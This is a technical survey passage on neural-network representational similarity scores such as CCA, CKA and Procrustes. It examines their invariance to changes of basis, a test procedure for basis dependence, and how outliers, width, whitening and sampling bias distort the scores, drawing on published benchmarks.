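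A stricter score can detect differences that a looser one misses, but how strict it should be depends on the data. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that each voxel, the smallest volume a brain scan resolves, averages the responses of many neurons. The axes of scan data therefore do not correspond to single neurons, and a match between a network unit and a voxel is weaker evidence about neural tuning than a match between two network units.

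### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for these scores. If two networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights, a layer in one should resemble the corresponding layer in the other more than any other layer. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score picked the right layer. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, measuring the activations at four points within each of the 12 sublayers.

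| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, range over the four points |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
| Nonlinear CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 89–98% |

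The convolutional networks had nine candidate layers, so random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time. CCA did no better, and the mean CCA correlation did much worse, while linear CKA was almost always right.

Layer width probably explains much of CCA's failure. The first layers of these networks have 16,384 units, and the last layer before the output has 64. With 50,000 training images, even 16,384 random units would explain about a third of the variance of any other unit, so a wide layer looks similar to any other layer. The transformers' layers all have the same width, and on them every score did far better than chance. The test is therefore strong evidence against using CCA on layers of very unequal width, but weaker evidence against its invariance class.

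In the transformer results, two of the four measuring points lie just before and just after the learned gains, which multiply each coordinate separately. CCA is invariant to such scaling, and its accuracy was 85.3 per cent at both points. The accuracy of linear CKA, which is not invariant to it, rose from 78.6 per cent before the gains to 95.6 per cent after them. The gains thus carry information that is consistent across networks, but we could absorb them into the next weights without changing any output. Researchers who report a CKA score near a normalisation step should state whether they measured before or after the gains.

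No score consistently did best in later studies. Klabunde and colleagues report this for other researchers' repeats of the layer-matching test, and it was also true of a benchmark that ran more than twenty scores on image, text and graph models.

Permuting neurons does not change any score in the table below. The other columns show which further transformations leave each score unchanged when each representation is transformed separately.

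| Score | Rotations | Uniform rescaling | Separate positive rescaling of units | All invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the kept subspace stays the same | only if the kept subspace stays the same |
| Projection-weighted CCA, system that sets the weights | no | yes | no | no |
| Projection-weighted CCA, other system | yes | yes | yes | yes |
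| Linear regression without a penalty, predictor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear regression without a penalty, target | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nonlinear CKA | yes | if σ follows the median distance | no | no |
| Procrustes cosine similarity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes distance without rescaling | yes | no | no | no |
| Partial whitening, α between 0 and 1 | yes | no | no | no |
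| RSA, Euclidean or cosine distance | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | only those that fix or reverse the all-ones vector | yes | no | no |
| RSA, Mahalanobis distance with Σ from the same activations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One-to-one matching distance, matrices scaled to length 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| Soft matching correlation | no | yes | yes | no |

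## How to run the test on a trained network

The invariances of CCA, CKA and the other similarity scores follow from their formulas, but a published measurement usually includes other steps, such as standardising the units, dropping some of them, choosing a number of components or setting a threshold. Any of these steps can depend on the coordinate axes even if the final score does not. To find out whether they do, we can change the basis of a trained network and repeat the whole measurement.

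### The procedure

1. Draw several random maps from the class that the architecture permits at the layer in question.
2. Apply each map to the activations, using the same map at every point of a trajectory if the permitted changes are common ones.
3. Write the inverse of the map into the neighbouring weights.
4. Run the changed network on test inputs and check that its outputs match the original ones up to rounding error.
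5. Repeat the whole measurement from the raw activations, including all preprocessing.
6. Compare the change with the change produced by a rerun that keeps the basis and differs only in its random seed.

To draw a random rotation, we fill a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and factor it into a rotation and a triangular matrix. We then choose the signs so that the triangular matrix has a positive diagonal, which makes all rotations equally likely. For a model with LayerNorm, Karasan draws the rotation this way in the directions perpendicular to the all-ones vector and leaves that vector fixed.

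A single permitted map that changes the measure proves that the measure depends on the basis. Finding no change under the maps tested is only evidence of invariance, so it is still worth proving invariance from the formula.

The output check has to come before any comparison of the measure. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) applies a similar procedure to gradient-based scores and treats the test as invalid if the outputs differ, because a change in the score could then come from a change in the function.

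Choosing the wrong class of maps usually produces a large error. *KroQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing diffusion transformers, tests normalisation layers on their own by rotating random vectors, normalising them and undoing the rotation. The result differed from normalising without rotation by at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for RMSNorm, but by order 1 for LayerNorm, batch normalisation and several others. LayerNorm failed because the test used an unrestricted rotation.

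How closely the outputs should match depends on the arithmetic. The outputs of Krishnagopal's small networks matched to within 10⁻¹⁴, but for language models Karasan required only identical output tokens and log-probability changes below 10⁻⁴.

Kim recommends comparing rankings and decisions as well as scores. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c preserves the output, but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim rescaled the heads of an ELECTRA sentiment classifier this way, then used the gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. Before removal, the original and rescaled models made the same predictions, but four of the 22 chosen heads differed. After removal, one model had an accuracy of 94.84 per cent and the other 50.92 per cent, about chance.

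If the measure uses random sampling, we can repeat the sampling with different seeds on the same network to see how much the result varies by chance. If the measure is deterministic, a rerun gives the same number, so any change beyond rounding error comes from the change of basis. We can then retrain the network from different random weights to see whether that change is large compared with the differences between training runs.

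If a measure fails, Kim repeats the test on the proposed replacement with the same maps.

### A path across checkpoints

Besides tortuosity, Krishnagopal's test of ten trajectories across checkpoints recorded path length and start-to-end distance. Each trajectory covered 100 training updates, and the maps acted on the 32 units of the last hidden layer. The means were:

| Map | Path length | Start-to-end distance | Tortuosity |
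|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.729 | 1.008 | 2.708 |
| Permutation | 2.729 | 1.008 | 2.708 |
| Rotation | 2.729 | 1.008 | 2.708 |
| Rescaling of each unit by 0.5 to 2 | 2.595 | 0.937 | 2.772 |

Rescaling shortened the path by 4.9 per cent and the start-to-end distance by 7.0 per cent. Tortuosity, the ratio of path length to distance, rose by only 2.4 per cent because these changes partly cancel. A ratio can therefore look more stable than either quantity in it.

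In Krishnagopal's experiment with equal training times, mean tortuosity after 100 updates was 2.575 for two factors, 2.708 for three and 3.428 for four. The increase of 0.064 from rescaling is about half the gap between two and three factors, but less than a tenth of the gap between three and four. The claim that four factors produce the least direct paths is therefore much safer than a claim about how two and three factors rank.

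### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

In Cain's tests, cosine similarity changed by an average of 0.133 in the digit classifier and 0.050 in the CIFAR-10 network, while both networks' predictions stayed the same.

Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map. The overlap, which is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.72 in both networks. If m of the ten neighbours stay, the overlap is m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 neighbours staying and 16 per cent changing. Cain overstates the change as about 28 per cent.

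The results also depend on how unevenly the map stretches different directions. Cain measured this by the condition number, which is the largest stretch factor divided by the smallest. A map with a condition number of 1 is a rotation, possibly with a uniform rescaling, and it left the CIFAR-10 similarities unchanged. At a condition number of 20, the average change in cosine similarity was 0.081, the overlap was 0.63, and the nearest neighbour changed for 37 per cent of inputs.

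A linear readout can undo an invertible map of any strength, so there is no natural limit on the strength of the map used in the test. The figures of 0.133 and 0.050 depend on the particular maps as well as the two networks, so a report of such a test should give the condition number of each map. Cain did not retrain the networks from different random initial weights, so it is unclear whether these changes are large compared with ordinary differences between training runs.

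### A component count that changes with the basis

Karasan tested a method for judging whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method takes a language model's activations for the text, with one row per token, and finds their top principal components. It then measures how much of the answer's activation vectors lies along those components.

The method uses parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. It makes 50 copies of the representation matrix and shuffles each column separately, so every unit keeps its values but the units no longer vary together. Starting with the largest component, it keeps each one whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile for the component of the same rank in the shuffled copies, and it stops at the first that doesn't.

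The experiment used five language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and questions from three datasets. Karasan drew five permitted rotations for each model, which gave 75 comparisons of 100 texts each. Half the texts contained the evidence. Karasan used separate examples in the original basis to set the threshold for deciding whether a text had enough evidence, then kept it fixed.

In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79 per cent of the texts, and the decision changed for 26 per cent. The count was typically about 39, and the median change was 2.

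Karasan then repeated the shuffling with a new seed for the four models with RMSNorm, without changing the basis:

| Median share of texts affected | Component count | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | 76% | 29% |
| New shuffling seed | 6% | 0% |

None of the 1,200 decisions changed with the seed, so 50 shuffles are enough to make them stable in a given basis. This control covers only the randomness of the shuffling, so it doesn't measure how much the decisions would vary between separately trained models.

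The fixed threshold may explain some of the changed decisions. The method ranks a text with evidence above one without it only about 70 per cent of the time, so many scores probably lie close to the threshold, where a small change can reverse the decision. But the ranking of the two texts for the same question, which does not depend on any threshold, also reversed in a median of 10 per cent of cases.

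Karasan also tested two scores computed from inner products, which rotations preserve. Rotation changed these scores by less than 10⁻⁷. They separated the texts about as well as the original method, so that method's dependence on the basis brought no visible benefit on this task.

### Why the shuffled reference depends on the axes

Suppose a text has 192 tokens and a layer has two units. The first unit's activation is 1 for half the tokens and −1 for the rest, and the second unit's is always 0. The principal components have variances of 1 and 0. Shuffling the first column doesn't change its variance, so the largest variance in every shuffled copy is also 1. The observed variance doesn't exceed this, so parallel analysis keeps no components.

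If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, both units alternate between 0.71 and −0.71, always with the same sign. The component variances are still 1 and 0. But each unit now has a variance of 0.5, and shuffling the columns separately breaks the correlation between them. The largest component variance in the shuffled copies is usually just above 0.5, with a 95th percentile of about 0.57. The observed value of 1 exceeds this, so parallel analysis keeps one component.

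Karasan proves that, for any covariance matrix S of the units, the average covariance matrix of the shuffled copies is the diagonal of S, with zeros elsewhere. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of S, which are the component variances, but changes its diagonal. Depending on the axes, the largest diagonal entry can lie anywhere between the average eigenvalue and the largest one.

The problem remains in LayerNorm models, where rotations must fix the all-ones vector. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) both have length 1 and coordinates that add up to 1, so an allowed rotation can turn the first into the second. If the activations vary only along the first direction, with a variance of 1, this rotation lowers the largest diagonal entry from 1 to 4/9. With 40 or more tokens, it also raises the component count from 0 to 1.

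The full method also divides each unit by its standard deviation before shuffling. Karasan only subtracted the means, to isolate the effect of the reference. Rotation then left the observed variances unchanged to about one part in a million, and Karasan used the same shuffles for the rotated and unrotated activations. The component count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts (95 per cent).

Standardisation removes most of this mechanism because it gives every unit the same variance in every basis. The counts in the full method still changed. One likely reason is that standardisation makes the observed variances depend on the basis too, but Karasan's experiment does not separate this from the remaining effects of the shuffling.

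### No reference can meet all three requirements

A better form of shuffling cannot solve the problem. Karasan proves that no reference made only from the activations can do all of the following:

- keep the distribution of every unit's values exactly,
- respect rotations, so that rotating the activations rotates the reference in the same way,
- remove the correlations between units.

The proof shows that the first two requirements rule out the last. We can rotate the activations so that any chosen direction becomes the first axis. The reference for the rotated activations must keep the distribution of values along that axis. Because the reference rotates with the activations, we can rotate both back, and the original reference must have the same distribution as the original activations along the chosen direction.

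This holds for every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two sets of points with the same distribution along every direction are the same set. So the reference must contain the original rows, possibly in a different order, and all the correlations stay the same.

Each practical reference gives up one requirement:

| Reference | Keeps each unit's distribution | Respects rotations | Removes correlations |
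|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column separately | yes | no | yes |
| Shuffle whole rows | yes | yes | no |
| Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction | no | yes | yes |

The theorem requires the full class of rotations, so it applies to the residual stream of RMSNorm models but not directly to LayerNorm models. It also does not cover references that use outside data. In a GELU hidden layer, the only symmetries are permutations, and shuffling each column separately is consistent with them.

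### Standardisation and other steps that depend on the axes

Klabunde and colleagues treat normalisation and changes in the number of dimensions as preprocessing, separate from the similarity measure. A paper can therefore use a rotation-invariant measure and still report a result that depends on the basis if its preprocessing does.

Per-unit standardisation made the word-to-word angles of He and colleagues depend on the axes. It can also change how many directions a layer seems to use. Suppose two units respond to four inputs with (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). These points are the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide. The units have standard deviations of 3 and 1, so standardising them turns the rectangle into a square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

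If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, each unit has a variance of 5. Standardising then divides both units' activations by √5, so the rectangle keeps its shape. The larger principal component holds 90 per cent of the variance, compared with 50 per cent when we standardise in the original basis. Depending on the basis, a researcher could conclude that the layer uses two directions equally or that it mostly uses one.

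Other common steps depend on the axes in simpler ways. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with these effects:

| Step | Before | After | Alternative that respects rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the most active unit | keeps all of the squared length | keeps half | keep the largest principal components |
| Count active units, as a measure of sparsity | 1 | 2 | measure how unevenly variance is spread over the components |
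| L1 distance from zero (sum of absolute coordinates) | 1 | 1.41 | Euclidean distance |

The alternatives measure different things, so they can serve as replacements only if the claim is not about individual units. In a layer with 768 units, a rotation can change an L1 distance by a factor of up to √768, or about 28.

Some measures depend on the axes by design. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) splits a layer's units into random halves, computes the distances between inputs from each half, and correlates the two sets of distances. The score is high if either half is enough to recover the relations between the inputs. Permutations don't affect the score because the splits are random. But rotating one representation to align its axes with its principal components reduced the score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while the linear CKA between the original and rotated versions was exactly 1.

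This dependence is appropriate for questions about subsets of units. Raju trained linear classifiers on random subsets of the units in 170 vision models. On five of six datasets, higher scores correlated with smaller differences between subsets, after controlling for how well the representation suited the task. Such a score is misleading only if someone presents it as a property of the representation in every basis.

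### Cosine similarity between learned embeddings

Rescaling can make cosine similarity arbitrary even in a simple linear model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, examined recommender systems that assign a vector to each user and each item. The dot product of the two vectors predicts the user's interest in the item. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by a constant and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by it leaves all predictions unchanged, but can change the cosine similarity between items:

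| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.60 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |

Whether training fixes these scales depends on how it penalises large values. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties, one of which applies to the product of the learned matrices. Rescaling does not change that product, so training with this penalty does not fix the scales. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one of the equally good solutions gives a cosine similarity of zero between every pair of different items.

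The other penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, much like the weight decay used to train neural networks. It determines the vectors up to a rotation, so the cosine similarities are unique. However, the penalty selects a scale for reasons unrelated to meaning, and Steck and colleagues point out that being unique does not make the cosine similarities the best measure of similarity in meaning.

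One proposed remedy is to compare users by their predicted interest in every item instead of by their learned vectors. The predictions don't depend on the scales, so this comparison doesn't either.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the coordinates generally violates this requirement, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because cosine similarity already divides by their lengths.

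Bouhsine's proof that no rescaling can meet the requirement that vectors have length 1 has some exceptions. The item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinates by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.5. The same rescaling preserves both lengths because the two items have the same squared coordinates. The proof holds when there are many varied items.

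### What whitening discards

In Cain's digits network, the variances along the principal components ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. After whitening, which Cain recommends as the fixed choice of coordinates, they differed from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁶ on average.

Many different matrices whiten the same data (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020, *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*). A measure that depends on single units, such as sparsity, can therefore still change with the basis after whitening.

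Whitening equalises the variances in the digits network by stretching the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weak directions contain mostly noise, the noise then affects distances as much as the main signal does.

Wadia and colleagues show that the original differences in variance can matter for learning. They prove that a network with a fully connected first layer and rotationally symmetric starting weights can learn from its training inputs only through their Gram matrix. Whitening removes information from that matrix, and in their experiments, networks trained on whitened data generalised worse.

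Whitening removes all the information in the Gram matrix if the activation vectors are linearly independent, because it turns the matrix into the identity. With more inputs than units, the loss is partial. For 768 units and 1,000 inputs, specifying the Gram matrix takes 473,472 independent numbers before whitening and 178,176 afterwards. With 100,000 inputs, the count falls by less than 1 per cent.

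Computing the whitening map from a single prompt's path can make the measurement meaningless. A path through GPT-2 Small has 13 points, and if they are linearly independent, this whitening makes every two points the same distance apart. The path then has a turning angle of 120 degrees at every layer and a directness of 1/12, whatever the prompt.

Whitening each checkpoint separately gives every checkpoint the same covariance matrix, so Krishnagopal's covariance trajectories would have zero length.

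Using a single whitening map for the whole trajectory avoids both problems, provided we compute it from a large sample of activations. For a path across checkpoints, for example, we could compute the map at the first checkpoint and use it at all the others. If the same invertible linear map is applied to the activations at every checkpoint, the whitened states change only by a common rotation, which leaves the Bures path length unchanged. The result still depends on which checkpoint we use to compute the whitening map, so the calculation is worth repeating with another one.

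## When similarity scores respond to the wrong features of the data

Permuting the hidden units does not change any of the usual similarity scores, and rotating them changes only a few. But a score unaffected by both can still drop almost to zero because the activations for one input moved, or stay near 1 after a network has lost information it needs. These faults come from how the score weighs the data, so a change of basis cannot reveal them.

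### Linear CKA depends mostly on the largest components

Linear CKA weights each match between two principal components by the product of their variances. So when we compare a representation with a slightly altered copy, a component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much.

In the earlier example of four pictures of dark and light animals and vehicles, a system could have the kind unit and the brightness unit scaled up threefold. The squared activations then sum to 36 for the brightness unit and 4 for the kind unit. We now replace one of these units with the match unit, which is uncorrelated with both, at the same scale as the unit it replaces.

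| Unit replaced | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine similarity | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (low variance) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Brightness (high variance) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For the first row, CKA is 36² / (36² + 4²) = 0.99, and the Procrustes similarity is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90. After this replacement, no linear readout can separate the animals from the vehicles, but CKA has fallen by only 0.01.

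*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule for how much a score falls when noise of equal variance replaces one component of the data. The loss in CKA grows with the square of the component's variance, while the loss in Procrustes similarity grows in proportion to the variance. The rule closely matched the scores on recordings from five experiments on monkeys.

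Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much this problem matters in BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted principal components of the last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original. They counted the damage as detectable once this distance exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. The classifier was 80 per cent accurate before any deletion, compared with 50 per cent for chance.

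| Score | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Whether CKA's emphasis on large components is a fault depends on what the score is used to show. The emphasis helps find what separately trained networks share, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that the shared part covers far fewer dimensions than the activations have. A high CKA score is therefore good evidence that two networks share their largest components, but weak evidence that they hold the same information.

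### Random data can reach a high score

Cloos and colleagues also tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to a set of brain recordings. During this process, they trained linear classifiers to read task information from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

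When the artificial data was optimised to match recordings from the frontal eye field, a brain region that helps control eye movements, it reached a CKA score near 1, but the classifiers still did worse on it than on the real recordings. Linear regression without a penalty or held-out data had the same problem. The optimisation reproduced the largest component first, and it reproduced the smaller ones much later with CKA than with Procrustes.

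There was no general threshold for a good score either. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which the classifiers had come 90 per cent of the way from chance to their accuracy on the real data. On one dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. For the Procrustes angle, rescaled so that 1 means identical, a score of about 0.5 was enough on one dataset, but more than 0.8 was needed on another.

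When Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores together on the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not vice versa. These experiments show that data can score highly without the relevant information, but not how often this happens in trained networks, because the artificial data did not come from networks trained on a task.

### One distant input can dominate the score

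Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that linear CKA can also be low for two representations that are nearly the same. They copy a centred representation, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs in place and move the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA score between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D.

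Here m is the average activation vector of the inputs that stayed in place, and the mean runs over all activation vectors x. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of component i. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It is 1 if one component holds all the variance, and p if p components share it equally.

The score drops because a large shift adds a component with very high variance. The copy's Gram matrix then reflects little except which inputs were shifted.

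The formula also covers a single outlier because, after centring, moving all the inputs but one is equivalent to moving that one in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier that originally had a typical length, and D equal to 16, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × 4, or about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 inputs have kept their positions relative to one another.

Davari and colleagues suggest the Procrustes method as a useful addition to CKA, but it does not solve this problem, since the Procrustes cosine similarity falls to about 0.01 in the same example. CCA hardly changes, provided there are more inputs than units. Any weighted sum of units whose weights are orthogonal to the shift has the same values in both copies, so all but one of the canonical correlations stay at 1. With 512 units, the mean correlation is at least 511/512, or about 0.998.

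Shifting some inputs but not others is generally not a linear map, so a score's invariances do not predict these results. The shift can also be harmless to the network, because the next layer computes exactly the same values if its weights have no component along the shift's direction.

Davari and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using activations from the last layer before the output for 10,000 images. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes, then moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross them. CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of the images correctly. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much farther.

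Such outliers also occur in ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that many late layers of large networks looked almost identical under CKA because of a few dominant images with similar characteristics.

Irrelevant noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong noise, spread over many other directions, to one of them. It shows that CKA then cannot exceed about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

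### Training a network to have a chosen score

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers in a network and show the results as a map. Davari and colleagues took a network with a test accuracy of 85.9 per cent and retrained it to produce a chosen map while keeping its outputs close to the original ones.

| Target | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| High CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
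| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |
| Maps resembling pictures, such as a Christmas tree or a carrot | 85.3–85.7% |

In the last hidden layer of the network with high similarity between all layers, part of one class had moved far from the other images. Training had produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although the objective did not explicitly include one.

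These networks have nearly the same accuracy as the original but do not compute exactly the same function. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore have very different CKA maps. Davari and colleagues say that the problematic shifts may never arise in many applications, and they advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with many downloaded models.

### Few inputs and many units make unrelated networks look alike

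Ordinary CKA is also biased upwards when a layer has many units and the researcher uses few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of independent random numbers. With N inputs and P₁ and P₂ units, the expected score is about

1 / √((1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂)).

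Two layers that have nothing in common would therefore get these scores:

| Inputs | Two layers of 768 units | Two layers of 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which contain the squared lengths of the activation vectors. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are small by comparison. Both matrices are then nearly multiples of the identity matrix, so their overlap is high. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions than random ones, so the bias is usually smaller than in the table.

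Debiased CKA removes the diagonals. We set the diagonal of each n × n Gram matrix to zero, then replace every other entry aᵢⱼ with

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of all the entries. The diagonal stays at zero, and the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables is the debiased score. It is close to 0 for unrelated data and can be negative.

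Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the images in the brain data so each response was paired with the wrong picture. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairs than for the shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled pairs and positive for the correct pairs in some brain regions. Only the debiased score showed the known pattern in which early visual regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later layers.

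When Murphy and colleagues applied the debiased score to magnetic recordings of brain activity, they found no similarity. The ordinary score was clearly positive, but it was just as high for shuffled images.

### Measuring only some of the units has the opposite effect

The usual debiased score corrects for a limited number of inputs, but not for a limited number of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it is too low when researchers record only a sample of a larger population, as they do in brains. If the full populations have participation ratios γ₁ and γ₂ and the samples contain Q₁ and Q₂ units, the debiased score is about

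true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)).

For two perfectly aligned populations with 300 effective dimensions and 200 recorded units each, this gives 0.40 instead of 1. In simulations of this kind, a new estimator by Chun and colleagues recovered a value close to 1.

The new estimator leaves out the terms that pair a unit with itself, so it depends on the axes. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 1 and 0. The omitted terms are the squared variances, which add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.5. Rotating the basis can therefore change the estimator, although permuting the units does not.

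This dependence is reasonable for brain recordings, because an electrode samples actual neurons. It would be a problem in a transformer's residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. A researcher who has recorded every unit there can use the ordinary debiased score, which rotations do not change.

### Larger models can appear to converge

Both width and depth can create a false trend in similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best score is higher by chance alone.

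*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* examines how this affects the claim that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even between vision and language. It corrects the scores in four steps:

1. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order in all its layers.
2. Find the best-matching pair of layers again.
3. Repeat this many times, and take a threshold τ that chance exceeds in only about 5 per cent of cases.
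4. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.33, for example. This procedure shuffles inputs, whereas the permutation test relabels hidden units.

The comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with matching texts. After the correction, linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

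A score based on nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. It measures the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. By chance this share would be 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, regardless of the number of units. The models therefore seem to become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall geometry converges.

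*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cautions that two models can rank all the distances between inputs identically and still differ in CKA, because one stretches large distances more than the other. The contrast between the two scores can therefore come from this stretching as well as from disagreement about which inputs are far apart. Correcting the best match over all layers can also affect the contrast.

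### What the benchmarks found

A useful score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. Ding and colleagues tested both requirements. In BERT models trained from different seeds, projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA gave a larger distance between the seventh layer and either the fourth or the tenth than between the seventh layers of the two models.

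They then measured whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and training seed | sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
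| Fine-tuning seed | sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it was never far behind the best score. Its average was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. In the third row, some differences between random seeds affected how the models handled unfamiliar sentences, so a good score may not always be one that ignores the seed.

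A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), has since weakened the case for any single score. It compared 24 scores on 14 architectures and seven datasets. Its six tests include whether a score can tell networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, and whether it rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones. A nearest-neighbour score did best for vision models. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

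Scaling the matrices to a standard size before applying Procrustes also made a large difference. One test measured how well the scores could be used to group BERT models by how many of their training labels were random. The result was 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without, where 1 is perfect. For image networks trained with different amounts of image distortion, scaling raised the result from 0.58 to 0.71. Invariance to uniform rescaling can therefore remove a relevant difference in one comparison and an irrelevant one in another.

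The benchmark is itself uncertain because it assumes that networks trained in the same way have similar representations. It also tests mainly the last hidden layer.

### The case for CKA and Procrustes

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest evidence for these two scores. The study compared 19 vision models on 17 sets of images, including silhouettes and distorted photographs. It used d′, the gap between two groups in units of their spread, to measure how well each score separated trained from untrained models. Procrustes had an average d′ of 3.70, compared with 0.87 for linear regression and 0.53 for CCA.

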